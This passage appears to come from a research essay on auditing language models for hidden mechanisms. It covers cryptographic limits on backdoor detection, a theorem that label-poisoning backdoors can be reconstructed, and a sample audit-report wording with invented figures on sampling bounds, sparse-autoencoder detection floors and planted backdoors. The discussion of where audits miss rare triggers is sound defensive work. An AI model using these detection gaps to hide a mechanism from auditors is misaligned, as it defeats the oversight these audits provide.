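All these impossibility results concern an attacker who designs a function to defeat the examiner. They do not show whether ordinary training ever produces an undetectable mechanism, how often it produces harmful ones, how rare those would be, or whether an auditor can find the mechanisms it does produce. The cryptographic results therefore do not excuse an auditor who misses an accidental mechanism, and an auditor who trusts the developer still cannot conclude that there is nothing to find.

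A recent theorem gives some reason to think that learned mechanisms are less well hidden than designed ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a trigger rule that enters training only through the labels of examples. Any training procedure that installs the rule is also an algorithm for learning it, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run that procedure and reconstruct the rule. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as a simple secret rule became easier to install, it also became easier to reconstruct, while a cryptographically hard rule resisted both installation and reconstruction.

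Similar reasoning probably applies to much of what a model learns from ordinary data. But unlike Kaneko's defender, an auditor looking for an unknown mechanism has no labelled examples of the trigger. The theorem also does not address whether a defender can detect that a backdoor exists.

### Wording an audit report

Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on harmful behaviour. Auditors should make the same distinction in their reports. They can accurately say they found no hidden behaviours only if they also describe where they looked, and no evidence they could have would show that the model has none. They should report the sampling bound, which concerns outputs, separately from the detection floor, which concerns features inside the model. They should also report how well each search performed on planted examples.

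Here is a possible wording, with invented figures:

> We drew 3 million conversations at random from the model's use between March and June 2026 and ran the model with its deployed settings. Our test for the harms listed in Annex A flagged none. The test caught 90% of planted examples, so we estimate, with 95% confidence, that these harms occur in fewer than 1.1 per million conversations of this kind, which could still mean 1,100 cases in a billion conversations. This estimate does not apply to inputs chosen to cause harm, or to uses that differ from those we sampled. We also trained two sparse autoencoders, each with about 1 million alive latents, on 10 billion tokens from the same source, at layer 16 only. We planted features a tenth as long as a typical activation vector. Each autoencoder recovered at least 49 of 50 that fired on one token in 100,000, but no more than 4 of 50 that fired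 on one token in 10 million. We examined the 5,000 latents selected by the procedure in Annex B and confirmed no harmful mechanism, but this analysis could have missed rarer or weaker features, features at other layers, and mechanisms spread over many latents. Finally, we added training data on virology and payment software, compared the model with its version before fine-tuning, and searched for inputs that produce the outputs listed in Annex C. These searches found 7 of 10 backdoors that a separate team had planted in copies of the model, but none that we could confirm in the model itself. Our results do not rule out a mechanism that responds to a trigger absent from our data and missed by our searches.
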